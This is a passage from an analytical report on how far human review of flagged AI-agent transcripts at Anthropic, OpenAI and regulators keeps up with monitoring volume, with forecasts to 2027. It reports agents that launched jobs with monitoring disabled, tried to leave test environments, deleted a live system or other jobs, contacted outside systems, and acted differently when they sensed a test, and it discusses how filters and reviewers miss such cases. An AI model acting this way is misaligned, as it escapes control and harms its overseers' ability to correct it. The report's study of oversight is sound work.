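| Los Angeles Times | No fixed deadline | Reading the date | A check before publication |
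| Minab | Years for the record, perhaps 48 hours for the last review | Recent images or an internet search | Connected records, and warnings that could stop a strike |

The hours saved by faster detection would have helped in these cases only if someone had used them to examine the right alert and had been able to act on the result. The clearest shortage of time was at Minab, where commanders were in a hurry.

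The Target and Los Angeles Times cases seem to support opposite remedies. Automatic deletion might have stopped the theft, while automatic publication spread the false earthquake. The right choice depends on the probability that an alert is real and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be that probability, B the harm that immediate action prevents if the alert is real, and C the harm it does if the alert is false. Acting without interpretation is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

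p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly deleting a harmless program takes two hours of staff time to fix and missing a malicious one takes 2,000, immediate deletion is worthwhile when more than about one alert in 1,000 is real. Even a detector whose alerts are right only 1% of the time is accurate enough. The threshold rises if a wrong deletion could shut down the tills during the Christmas season, which may be why a retailer would leave automatic deletion off. A missile strike could kill people who were never a threat, so the probability that the warning is real has to be very high before anyone launches one. Reviewers can also raise that probability by checking, which is worth the delay unless the benefit of acting shrinks quickly in the meantime.

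### What inquiries leave out

These cases cannot show how often haste or neglect causes harm, because inquiries follow failures. If Target's team had deleted the malicious program on 30 November, they would have closed the ticket and there would have been no Senate analysis. If a reviewer had taken the school off the target list, the public would probably never have heard of it.

Studying only the failures can make the method with the lower failure rate look worse. Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 alerts, 9,000 of them quickly and 1,000 slowly. Of the quick decisions, 18 end badly (0.2%), and of the slow ones, four do (0.4%). An inquiry into all 22 failures would find that 82% followed a quick decision and might recommend slowing down, although quick decisions were half as likely to fail. Even the full records would not settle which method is better, because the slow decisions may have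 concerned harder cases.

Counts of failures also depend on who has to report them. The Joint Commission's database, a voluntary system according to *Joint Commission issues alert on alarm fatigue*, recorded 80 alarm-related deaths. Over a similar period, a database at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recorded more than 560, according to The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013). Neither figure includes the patients nurses saved by answering an alarm, or the number of alarms that sounded.

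Hindsight also makes the decision by Target's analysts hard to judge. Investigators know which alert mattered, but the analysts had to pick it out from all the others. Judging them fairly would require knowing what other alerts they received that week and how they handled them, which the Senate analysis does not include.

Some organisations do record quick responses that worked, such as the curl project, which published an account of the serious flaw it confirmed within hours in September. Armed forces could assess the effects of all AI-assisted strikes, including those that seem to have gone well. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A security centre could make similar checks at modest expense by having an analyst reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts each month.

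## What the bodies that oversee advanced AI receive, and how long they have

Oversight bodies publish much less about their work than hospitals or security centres do. The public record consists of a few figures for how much material they receive, a few response times and the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. It shows that company review teams receive far more material than people could read, and that governments mostly wait for companies to write to them.

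### What Anthropic's reviewers read

AI companies use their own models as agents that write code and run experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. Each agent leaves a transcript, also called a trajectory, of its instructions and actions. Other AI models, called monitors, read the transcripts and flag output that might be harmful, though many flags may be false alarms.

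Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000, though the two numbers may not describe the same weeks. The 50 comes from the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, which covers a period ending on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blogger's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same number and adds that AI control researchers do the reviewing. For the flags, Pistillo and colleagues also draw on a later Anthropic post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Wheatley (2026) dates to 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

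Software does nearly all the triage. A second program filters out likely false positives, and AI summarises what remains before a person sees it. Some filtering is unavoidable, because reading 100,000 flags a week at five minutes each would take 208 people working full time. But if only one flag in 1,000 pointed to a real problem, there would be 100 real problems a week, twice the number of transcripts that people read. Anthropic has not published the true share, and it said in the risk report that it had not extensively tested the summaries and the human review.

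Reviewing 50 transcripts at an hour each would take one person little more than a working week, so the number may reflect how strictly the software filters rather than how many the reviewers could handle. Anthropic does not publish how many people share the work, how long they spend on each transcript or what other work they have.

Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. People therefore read at most about one in a million. According to ai.rud.is, the monitors cover some kinds of internal traffic in full and sample others at rates as low as 0.02%. If Anthropic sampled more, the number of flags would rise even if the agents behaved the same.

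A low count can also mean that detection was switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors, who generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging of flags, so no flags from this traffic reached review for eleven months. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

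### What OpenAI's reviewers read

Pistillo and colleagues infer from a post OpenAI published in March 2026 that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions for review, or 10 to 100 per million. The range is wide because they had to work it out from what OpenAI disclosed. The share looks much higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's figure covers coding sessions, whereas Anthropic's covers all transcripts on one platform.

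The March figure is also out of date. OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.) A week earlier, the evaluation group METR had reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI did not monitor these runs when METR's test began. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring considerably within months. Four automated layers now come before the human response, and the last two investigate suspicious cases. It is unclear how many cases reach a person each week.

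The amount of activity to monitor is growing quickly. By November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. For a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, it ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read the 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) the agents generated. Reviewers of such a project can read only what software selects for them.

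The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found published information about this kind of monitoring only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors with artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how many of these transcripts its monitors flag, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees had noticed, which is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only the obvious cases.

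### From flag to fix

Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments track "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three intervals: from an AI agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the review to a fix.

Their example is an OpenAI incident in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and someone stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Sensing and waiting took 18 minutes, while interpretation, decision and response took 150. Faster detection could have removed at most a tenth of the total. In its technical report on another incident, OpenAI expects staff to either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If the same expectation applied here, staff missed it by two hours.

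Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is new. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a distribution of these times, so OpenAI's three minutes could be typical or unusually fast.

The first interval, between an incident and its discovery, can be by far the longest. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office cites Anthropic's account of an April 2026 incident that nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic started checking its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure. Searching past transcripts also takes a great deal of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet.

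Anthropic has since added a classifier that responds before anyone interprets what it has detected. When it detects a model trying to leave a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Ending a test by mistake does little harm, so by the rule p > C / (B + C) the classifier makes sense even if few of its flags are real. It would be harder to justify on an expensive training run, where a false alarm could waste days of work.

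Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening review time as an alarm. Queueing theory supports this, since waiting times rise steeply before a team has used all its working hours. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear (100 weeks at that rate). But the 50 transcripts people review each week are what remains after filtering, and a filter that passed one flag in 2,000 would send them only two or three of the 5,000. Reviewers might then keep up while missing most of the incident.

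A company could also keep its review time short by filtering more strictly. Review time should therefore be read alongside the share of flags that software closes alone, which Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately. They also propose testing reviewers by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. American airport security tests its baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens. Nobody has published such a test of the people who review AI agents, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

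### Deadlines for telling governments

Three jurisdictions have rules on when an AI company must report a serious incident. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice adds detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | First report due | When the clock starts | Position in December 2026 |
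|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | In force |
| EU code of practice | 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted; 5 days for a serious security breach, such as theft of a model; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | Applies to companies that signed it |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | In force |
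| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These periods are long enough for a company to interpret an incident before reporting it. Companies that signed the EU code must then send updates at least every four weeks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines apply to the companies, not to the officials who read the reports.

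As The Next Web points out, every such duty begins only when a company knows about the incident. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the incident that Anthropic missed for three months, and Anthropic had recognised it on 23 July, the report would have been due on 7 August, more than three months after the event. Better detection inside the companies, rather than a stricter deadline, would bring such reports forward.

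Faster detection would probably bring oversight bodies more reports, although the legal definitions exclude many events. In California, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Much of the misbehaviour that monitors flag would not qualify. OpenAI has started to publish some of it voluntarily. In September, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous six months. OpenAI chose which cases to include, so the number of reports does not show how often its models misbehave.

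### Who reads the reports, and how long testers get

In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them supervise the largest models, because the office also promotes AI research and innovation. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not regulate them, had more than 100 technical staff that year. The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), does not seem to publish a headcount.

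Regulators also receive long documents on a schedule. Companies that signed the EU code must give the AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, so officials may get no time to read it before the public can use the model. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, which at three minutes a page takes more than nine hours to read, not counting time to check its claims. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi found almost all of the document meaningfully new, which makes it valuable but hard to skim.

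Outside testers work to tighter schedules than the people who read reports. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks, and one of its staff had earlier spent three weeks on Anthropic's. ai.rud.is reports that the UK institute ran one security challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without authorisation. When Anthropic published its risk report more than two weeks later, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

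Outside testers are limited by confidentiality as well as time. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions, but a regulator relying on the public version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

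In the United States, the next deadlines come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start up to a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The agreement adds people whose job is interpretation, but how many there will be and how many hours they will have are not public.

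### Looking for loss of control from outside

Governments could also gather some information themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that an international body, independent of the AI companies, search openly available information for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. Software would collect the material and people would check it. The proposal is based on published research and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigations.

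The specialists list 12 kinds of evidence and give priority to three. The first is conversations with AI systems that users post publicly, in which a system appears to deceive or defy them. A project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. The second is unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers. The third is any mismatch between an AI system's account of its work and what it did. They also considered it a useful warning sign when a system does far more than its task requires.

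Bollinger and colleagues say that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold the most revealing records. In June they had no confirmed cases on which to test their methods. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and others have disclosed incidents in which agents attacked outside systems, so researchers could now check whether open sources would have revealed these incidents before the companies did.

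Such a body would create new work for whoever validates its findings. Public conversations are plentiful, a posted transcript may be edited or staged, and real loss of control is rare, so most leads would probably be false. The interviews also showed that as agents prove useful, users review their output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. No collection software solves this problem, and investigators would have to watch the people as well as the AI to detect it.

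### What is not public

Regulators do not publish how many incident reports they receive or how many hours they spend on each. An official who receives two reports a year could study each for weeks, but one who receives two a day could do little more than file them. Companies do not disclose how many reviewers they employ, how often reviewers overrule the software, or what share of flags turn out to be real. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot calculate the utilisation of any oversight body. When the American standards agency NIST gave up full coverage of its vulnerability database, it did publish the volume of submissions and its own output.

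GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of model output they monitor, how many artificial attacks reach a reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI to set a common standard for these disclosures. Neither proposal covers how many minutes a reviewer spends on one transcript, which is the figure that best shows whether faster detection has left more time to think.

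California may provide the first count of incident reports. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the summary gives a total, outsiders could compare it with the size of the office's staff.

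## What the evidence predicts for AI oversight

Nobody has run a trial of faster detection inside an AI oversight body. Forecasts for these bodies have to rely on evidence from hospitals, security operations centres and newsrooms, so their accuracy depends on how closely those settings resemble AI oversight.

### How far the comparison holds

Serious events are rare in all of these places. Over about five months, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions, according to AiNews. It escalated roughly 1,000 conversations for human review, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and none reached the highest severity level. Staffing in oversight bodies also doesn't rise with the number of alerts. Outsiders set many of the deadlines, as clients do for news agencies.

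The SOC is the closest match, because its staff also watch something that may hide. An AI model may behave differently when observed, unlike a failing heart on a ward monitor. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust to them, and a case in which OpenAI's agents launched jobs with monitoring disabled. According to Rep. Casar's office, in one incident that Anthropic disclosed, the model reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself they were simulated. Reviewers have to judge such reasoning as well as the action, so interpretation takes longer than on a ward, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety.

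Reviews are more likely to lose depth unnoticed in AI oversight than in a hospital, because a hospital learns within days which patients deteriorated, while an AI review team may never learn that it closed a flag wrongly. Without known answers, the team cannot calculate what share of its flags are real or notice that its reading has become shallower. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI help and 90 minutes per transcript did not reliably beat chance, and that the best AI models probably did somewhat better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

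Some failures might also be permanent. Bollinger and colleagues point out that regulators often learn from experience after a product is in use, which does not work if nobody can regain control. The existing accident they cite is milder. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug fix, but it deleted a live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. In the rule p > C / (B + C), the possibility of permanent harm makes B very large, so a company should stop an agent on much weaker evidence than a retailer needs to delete a program. Staff must then examine more stops, but the larger B also gives managers a stronger reason to pay for those staff.

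Organisations differ in how much control they have over the inflow. An AI company decides how many agents it runs and how many reviewers it employs, which puts it in Mozilla's position rather than curl's, though its review team usually makes neither decision. A regulator has to accept every report the law requires, so it cannot limit how many arrive in a given month.

Overseers of AI agents have two advantages over nurses. An agent's work is mostly recorded as text, so gathering the evidence takes little effort, and a reviewer can stop the agent before reading the record, whereas a nurse cannot pause a patient's illness. Both advantages depend on monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs,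 but has no monitoring record to check this against.

### A forecast for one review team

If a company's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly Anthropic's figure, and interpreting each flag takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours a week, or some 950 people working 35 hours each. A team of eight to nine people, with 300 hours a week between them, could review 900 flags, or 0.9%.

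Only the number of flags is based on published work. Twenty minutes is probably too long for a case where an agent ran a forbidden but harmless command, and far too short for subtle sabotage, given how badly people did with 90 minutes. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Case | Flags a week | Minutes per flag | Flags the team can read | Share read | People needed to read all |
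|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100,000 | 20 | 900 | 0.9% | 952 |
| AI drafts the interpretation, modest saving | 100,000 | 14.8 | 1,215 | 1.2% | 706 |
| AI drafts the interpretation, large saving | 100,000 | 2 | 9,000 | 9% | 95 |
| Flags double | 200,000 | 20 | 900 | 0.45% | 1,905 |
| Flags double, modest saving | 200,000 | 14.8 | 1,215 | 0.6% | 1,411 |

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest time saving in an experiment on court work. 66 law students checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant that made a recommendation and quoted the passages supporting it, they were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. Judging whether an AI agent is misbehaving is much less clear-cut than judging whether a legal requirement is met, so AI assistance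 may help less with oversight.

The two-minute case is arithmetic, and no experiment supports it. A reviewer that fast would mostly be accepting the draft. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on questions where the AI was unsure, its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when it was right and brought no clear gain when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which 30% of drafts contained an error. When reviewers were told the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and the wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no error got through. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes afterwards.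 A prompt set the rates and costs in this test, so it is better evidence of how trust changes the incentive to check than of how tired employees behave.

Flags could plausibly double within a year. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that its model led rose from under 1% to 26%. Better coverage would also add flags. Anthropic's monitors sample some internal traffic at 0.2%, and according to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all occurred in that traffic. Sampling it at 2% would produce about ten times as many flags from it. A 1.35-fold increase in flags would cancel the modest saving from AI drafts, so if flags doubled every year, the saving would last about five months.

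A weaker filter is the most dangerous case because it does not change the table. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flags are real, the filter puts 90 of them among the 900 that people read, and reviewers recognise 80% of the real ones they see. They find 72 and the company misses 28. If the filter passes only 60 of the real flags, reviewers find 48 and the company misses 52. The team still reads 900 flags in 300 hours, so nobody on it feels busier. The Next Web reported that the disappearance of flags from Anthropic's contractor traffic also went unnoticed for eleven months.

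### Three outcomes by the end of 2027

Review teams at the largest AI companies will most likely be reviewing each item in less depth by December 2027 (roughly 55%). An open decision to give up full coverage has about a 30% chance, and a real gain in time for interpretation about 15%. These estimates rest on judgements about which precedents fit best, and a well-informed reader could reasonably move each by ten points.

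The depth of review can fall in two ways. Reviewers can spend fewer minutes on each flag, or software can close a growing share of flags under a rule that nobody outside has seen. Either happens if flags grow faster than staff hours and nobody decides what to leave out. The Los Angeles court studied by Worledge and colleagues is an example of the first. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case, while research assistants who applied the rules carefully needed 14. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented them altogether. Reviewers of AI agents can also rush their checks without a heavy caseload. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one researcher checked 90 transcripts with a program's labels already on the screen, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in a single step.

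Organisations decide openly what to leave unreviewed only when the volume is too large for managers to pretend to cover it and someone outside asks for the figures. NIST made such a decision about its vulnerability database, and curl moved minor flaws into public view. Anthropic has gone part of the way by publishing its sampling rates and the number of transcripts people read, but it has not published a rule for which flags no person will see. The common standards for internal controls, due in January 2027, could require such a rule, which is the main reason the estimated chance of an open decision is as high as 30%.

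Interpretation gives reviewers more time only if the number of flags that need a person grows more slowly than the break-even rate and managers let reviewers keep the hours saved. The best precedents are Kaiser's remote nurses and Mozilla's engineers, whose employers controlled how much work came in and paid for the follow-up. AI companies could do the same, but they have a strong incentive not to. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that its model's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a manager who wants faster research will see careful reviewers as a cause of delay.

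Government officials, by contrast, may have plenty of time for the few reports that reach them, but they lack evidence because companies choose most of what they see. The chance that they gain time to deliberate in 2027 is perhaps one in three, and it would shrink once companies' own detection improves and reports multiply.

### If AI interprets as well as senses

The 950 people in the starting case may not be needed. AI already sorts and summarises the flags, and it can read 33,000 hours' worth of transcripts in a night. If it also reaches better verdicts than people do, review no longer has to limit growth, since a company can add AI reviewers as fast as it adds agents. There is substantial evidence that it does. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone. But in the 171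 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. On decision tasks, AI alone beat people by a wide margin. Adding a tired human reviewer to a good AI reviewer could therefore make oversight worse, and the models in Shenoy's test were probably already better than people.

Defenders of human review answer that somebody accountable still has to approve the result. Naito argues that a probabilistic system itself needs checking, and that a person who signs off on an unchecked system "certifies what has not been reviewed". The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a tool in which AI flags doubtful replies and people decide whether they are failures, because models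 can be unreliable at judging statements in context. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports this split, although the comparison was exploratory.

Requiring a person to sign off on decisions can become a formality. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, experimenters secretly told people's AI agents to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A person can also be accountable without reading every item. The head of a laboratory answers for thousands of tests by checking samples, without repeating them all.

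Sampling works badly for rare events, however. Suppose AI reviewers close 100,000 flags a week, including 100 that are real problems. A person who checked 300 closed flags at random would find no mistake about three times in four. To show with 95% confidence that the AI wrongly closes no more than ten flags a week, the team would have to read about 30,000 closed flags without finding an error. That would take all of its 300 weekly hours for 33 weeks. Tests with planted flaws take far less time. If the AI catches all of 300 planted flaws, its miss rate for flaws of that kind is probably below 1%. But testers can plant only the failures they can imagine, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

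AI will therefore probably do most of the reading, and the case for this gets stronger with each generation of models. The bottleneck then becomes measuring how often the AI reviewer is wrong, which is a smaller job than reading 100,000 flags but harder to do well. A company that measured this properly could justify having people read less, but outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a company that hadn't measured it.

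### Measures that helped elsewhere, and their cost here

*Reserved staff.* Kaiser's remote nurses are again the precedent, though a dedicated team at another hospital did not reduce deaths. Anthropic's reviewers are also safety researchers, so reviewing flags takes time away from improving monitors. Companies could train other people to review the ordinary flags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the work. Both cost money. A rotating team needs more trained people than a fixed one, and the engineer who best understands an agent's work is often the one waiting for it, so someone else must learn enough to review it.

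*A protected minimum time per item.* Raising the minimum from 20 minutes to an hour would cut the flags that the 300-hour team can read from 900 to 300. Naito suggests using records and planted errors to find the workload at which reviewers' errors begin to rise, and staying below it. For a team that has never measured its errors, that is better than picking a round number. A harder problem is that an agent can keep acting while its flag waits. A company can stop the agent first and read later, as Anthropic already does in its test environments, but only where a mistaken stop does little harm. A minimum time also doesn't make reviewers think. If they wrote down their own verdict before seeing the AI's, there would at least be a record of where the two differ, but they would lose some of the time the AI's draft saves.

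A company could copy the open-source pilot by GitHub and Microsoft and make the team that launched an agent explain any flags raised about it before a reviewer sees them. The Microsoft researchers had no reason to hide a flaw in somebody else's code, but a team with a deadline has a strong incentive to call its own agent's behaviour harmless. Regulators already depend on this kind of arrangement, since companies investigate their own incidents before reporting them. The team can usefully gather evidence, but it is dangerous to let it decide whether its agent's behaviour was harmless. A regulator that relies on such checks needs access to a random sample of the raw records.

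*Caps on inflow.* Of the five measures, only a cap can slow the growth of the load. The cap has to apply to the agents, because a company could meet a cap on flags alone by raising the threshold. Monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so a team that reads 900 flags a week could fully cover 450,000 to 900,000 transcripts, against the 50 to 100 million that Anthropic's agents seem to produce. No company would cut its agents' work by 99%, but it could cap the small share of agents that can change training runs or the monitoring itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for commercial agents, in which a flood of escalations automatically narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. The design attaches a named person's identity to each approval but does nothing about how well that person reviews it.

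Companies can also slow model development itself. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it built new safeguards, according to an account that thezvi quotes. A company that pauses loses time against competitors that do not. Regulators have no equivalent option, and limiting incident reports would defeat the purpose of having them. Public bodies that try to limit ordinary submissions can also face legal challenges. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 that restricted the number of claims per application, then withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

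If a company were as open as NIST about what its staff leave unexamined, an AI agent could learn where nobody is looking, since models learn from public text. Anthropic left some weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A workable compromise would be to give regulators the full rule for choosing which flags people read, publish the share of flags in each broad class that no person reads, and read some flags at random from every class. Random reading leaves less time for the most suspicious flags, but it is the only protection against a filter that fails in a way nobody expected.

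### What to watch in 2027

Five quantities would separate the three outcomes within a year. Companies already hold most of the data, and planted flaws would supply the rest.

| Quantity | Interpretation gains time | Depth per item falls | Coverage openly given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median staff minutes per flag read | Rises | Falls | Holds steady |
| Share of flags that software closes alone | Holds steady or falls | Rises without explanation | Rises under a published rule |
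| Share of planted flaws that nobody catches | Falls | Rises | Falls in priority classes, may rise elsewhere |
| Time from flag to human review, slowest tenth | Falls | Rises | Holds steady in priority classes |
| Share of deliberately wrong AI drafts that reviewers overturn | Rises | Falls | Holds steady |

Any one of these measures can mislead. Minutes per flag may fall because the flags have become easier, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends watching for review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't grow as the agents' work becomes more complex. The wait for the slowest tenth of flags matters more than the average wait, because a team can keep its average low by dealing with easy flags first. Review time for the flags people read should also rise when AI handles the easy ones, so a rise of a few minutes would be weak evidence that interpretation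 has benefited. A rise together with fewer missed flaws would be much better evidence.

Outsiders can make a cruder estimate from a company's total flags and total review hours. If flags grow by half in a year and review hours by a fifth, the staff time available per flag falls by 20%. Outsiders can also record how each disclosed incident was discovered. Monitors should be finding a growing share of incidents before victims, journalists or staff who notice that their jobs have disappeared.

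Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, it will publish two more by the end of August 2027, and both should state how many transcripts people read each week. If that number is still near 50 while the number of flags has doubled, and there is no published rule and no test of the human reviewers, that would suggest people are reviewing transcripts less thoroughly.
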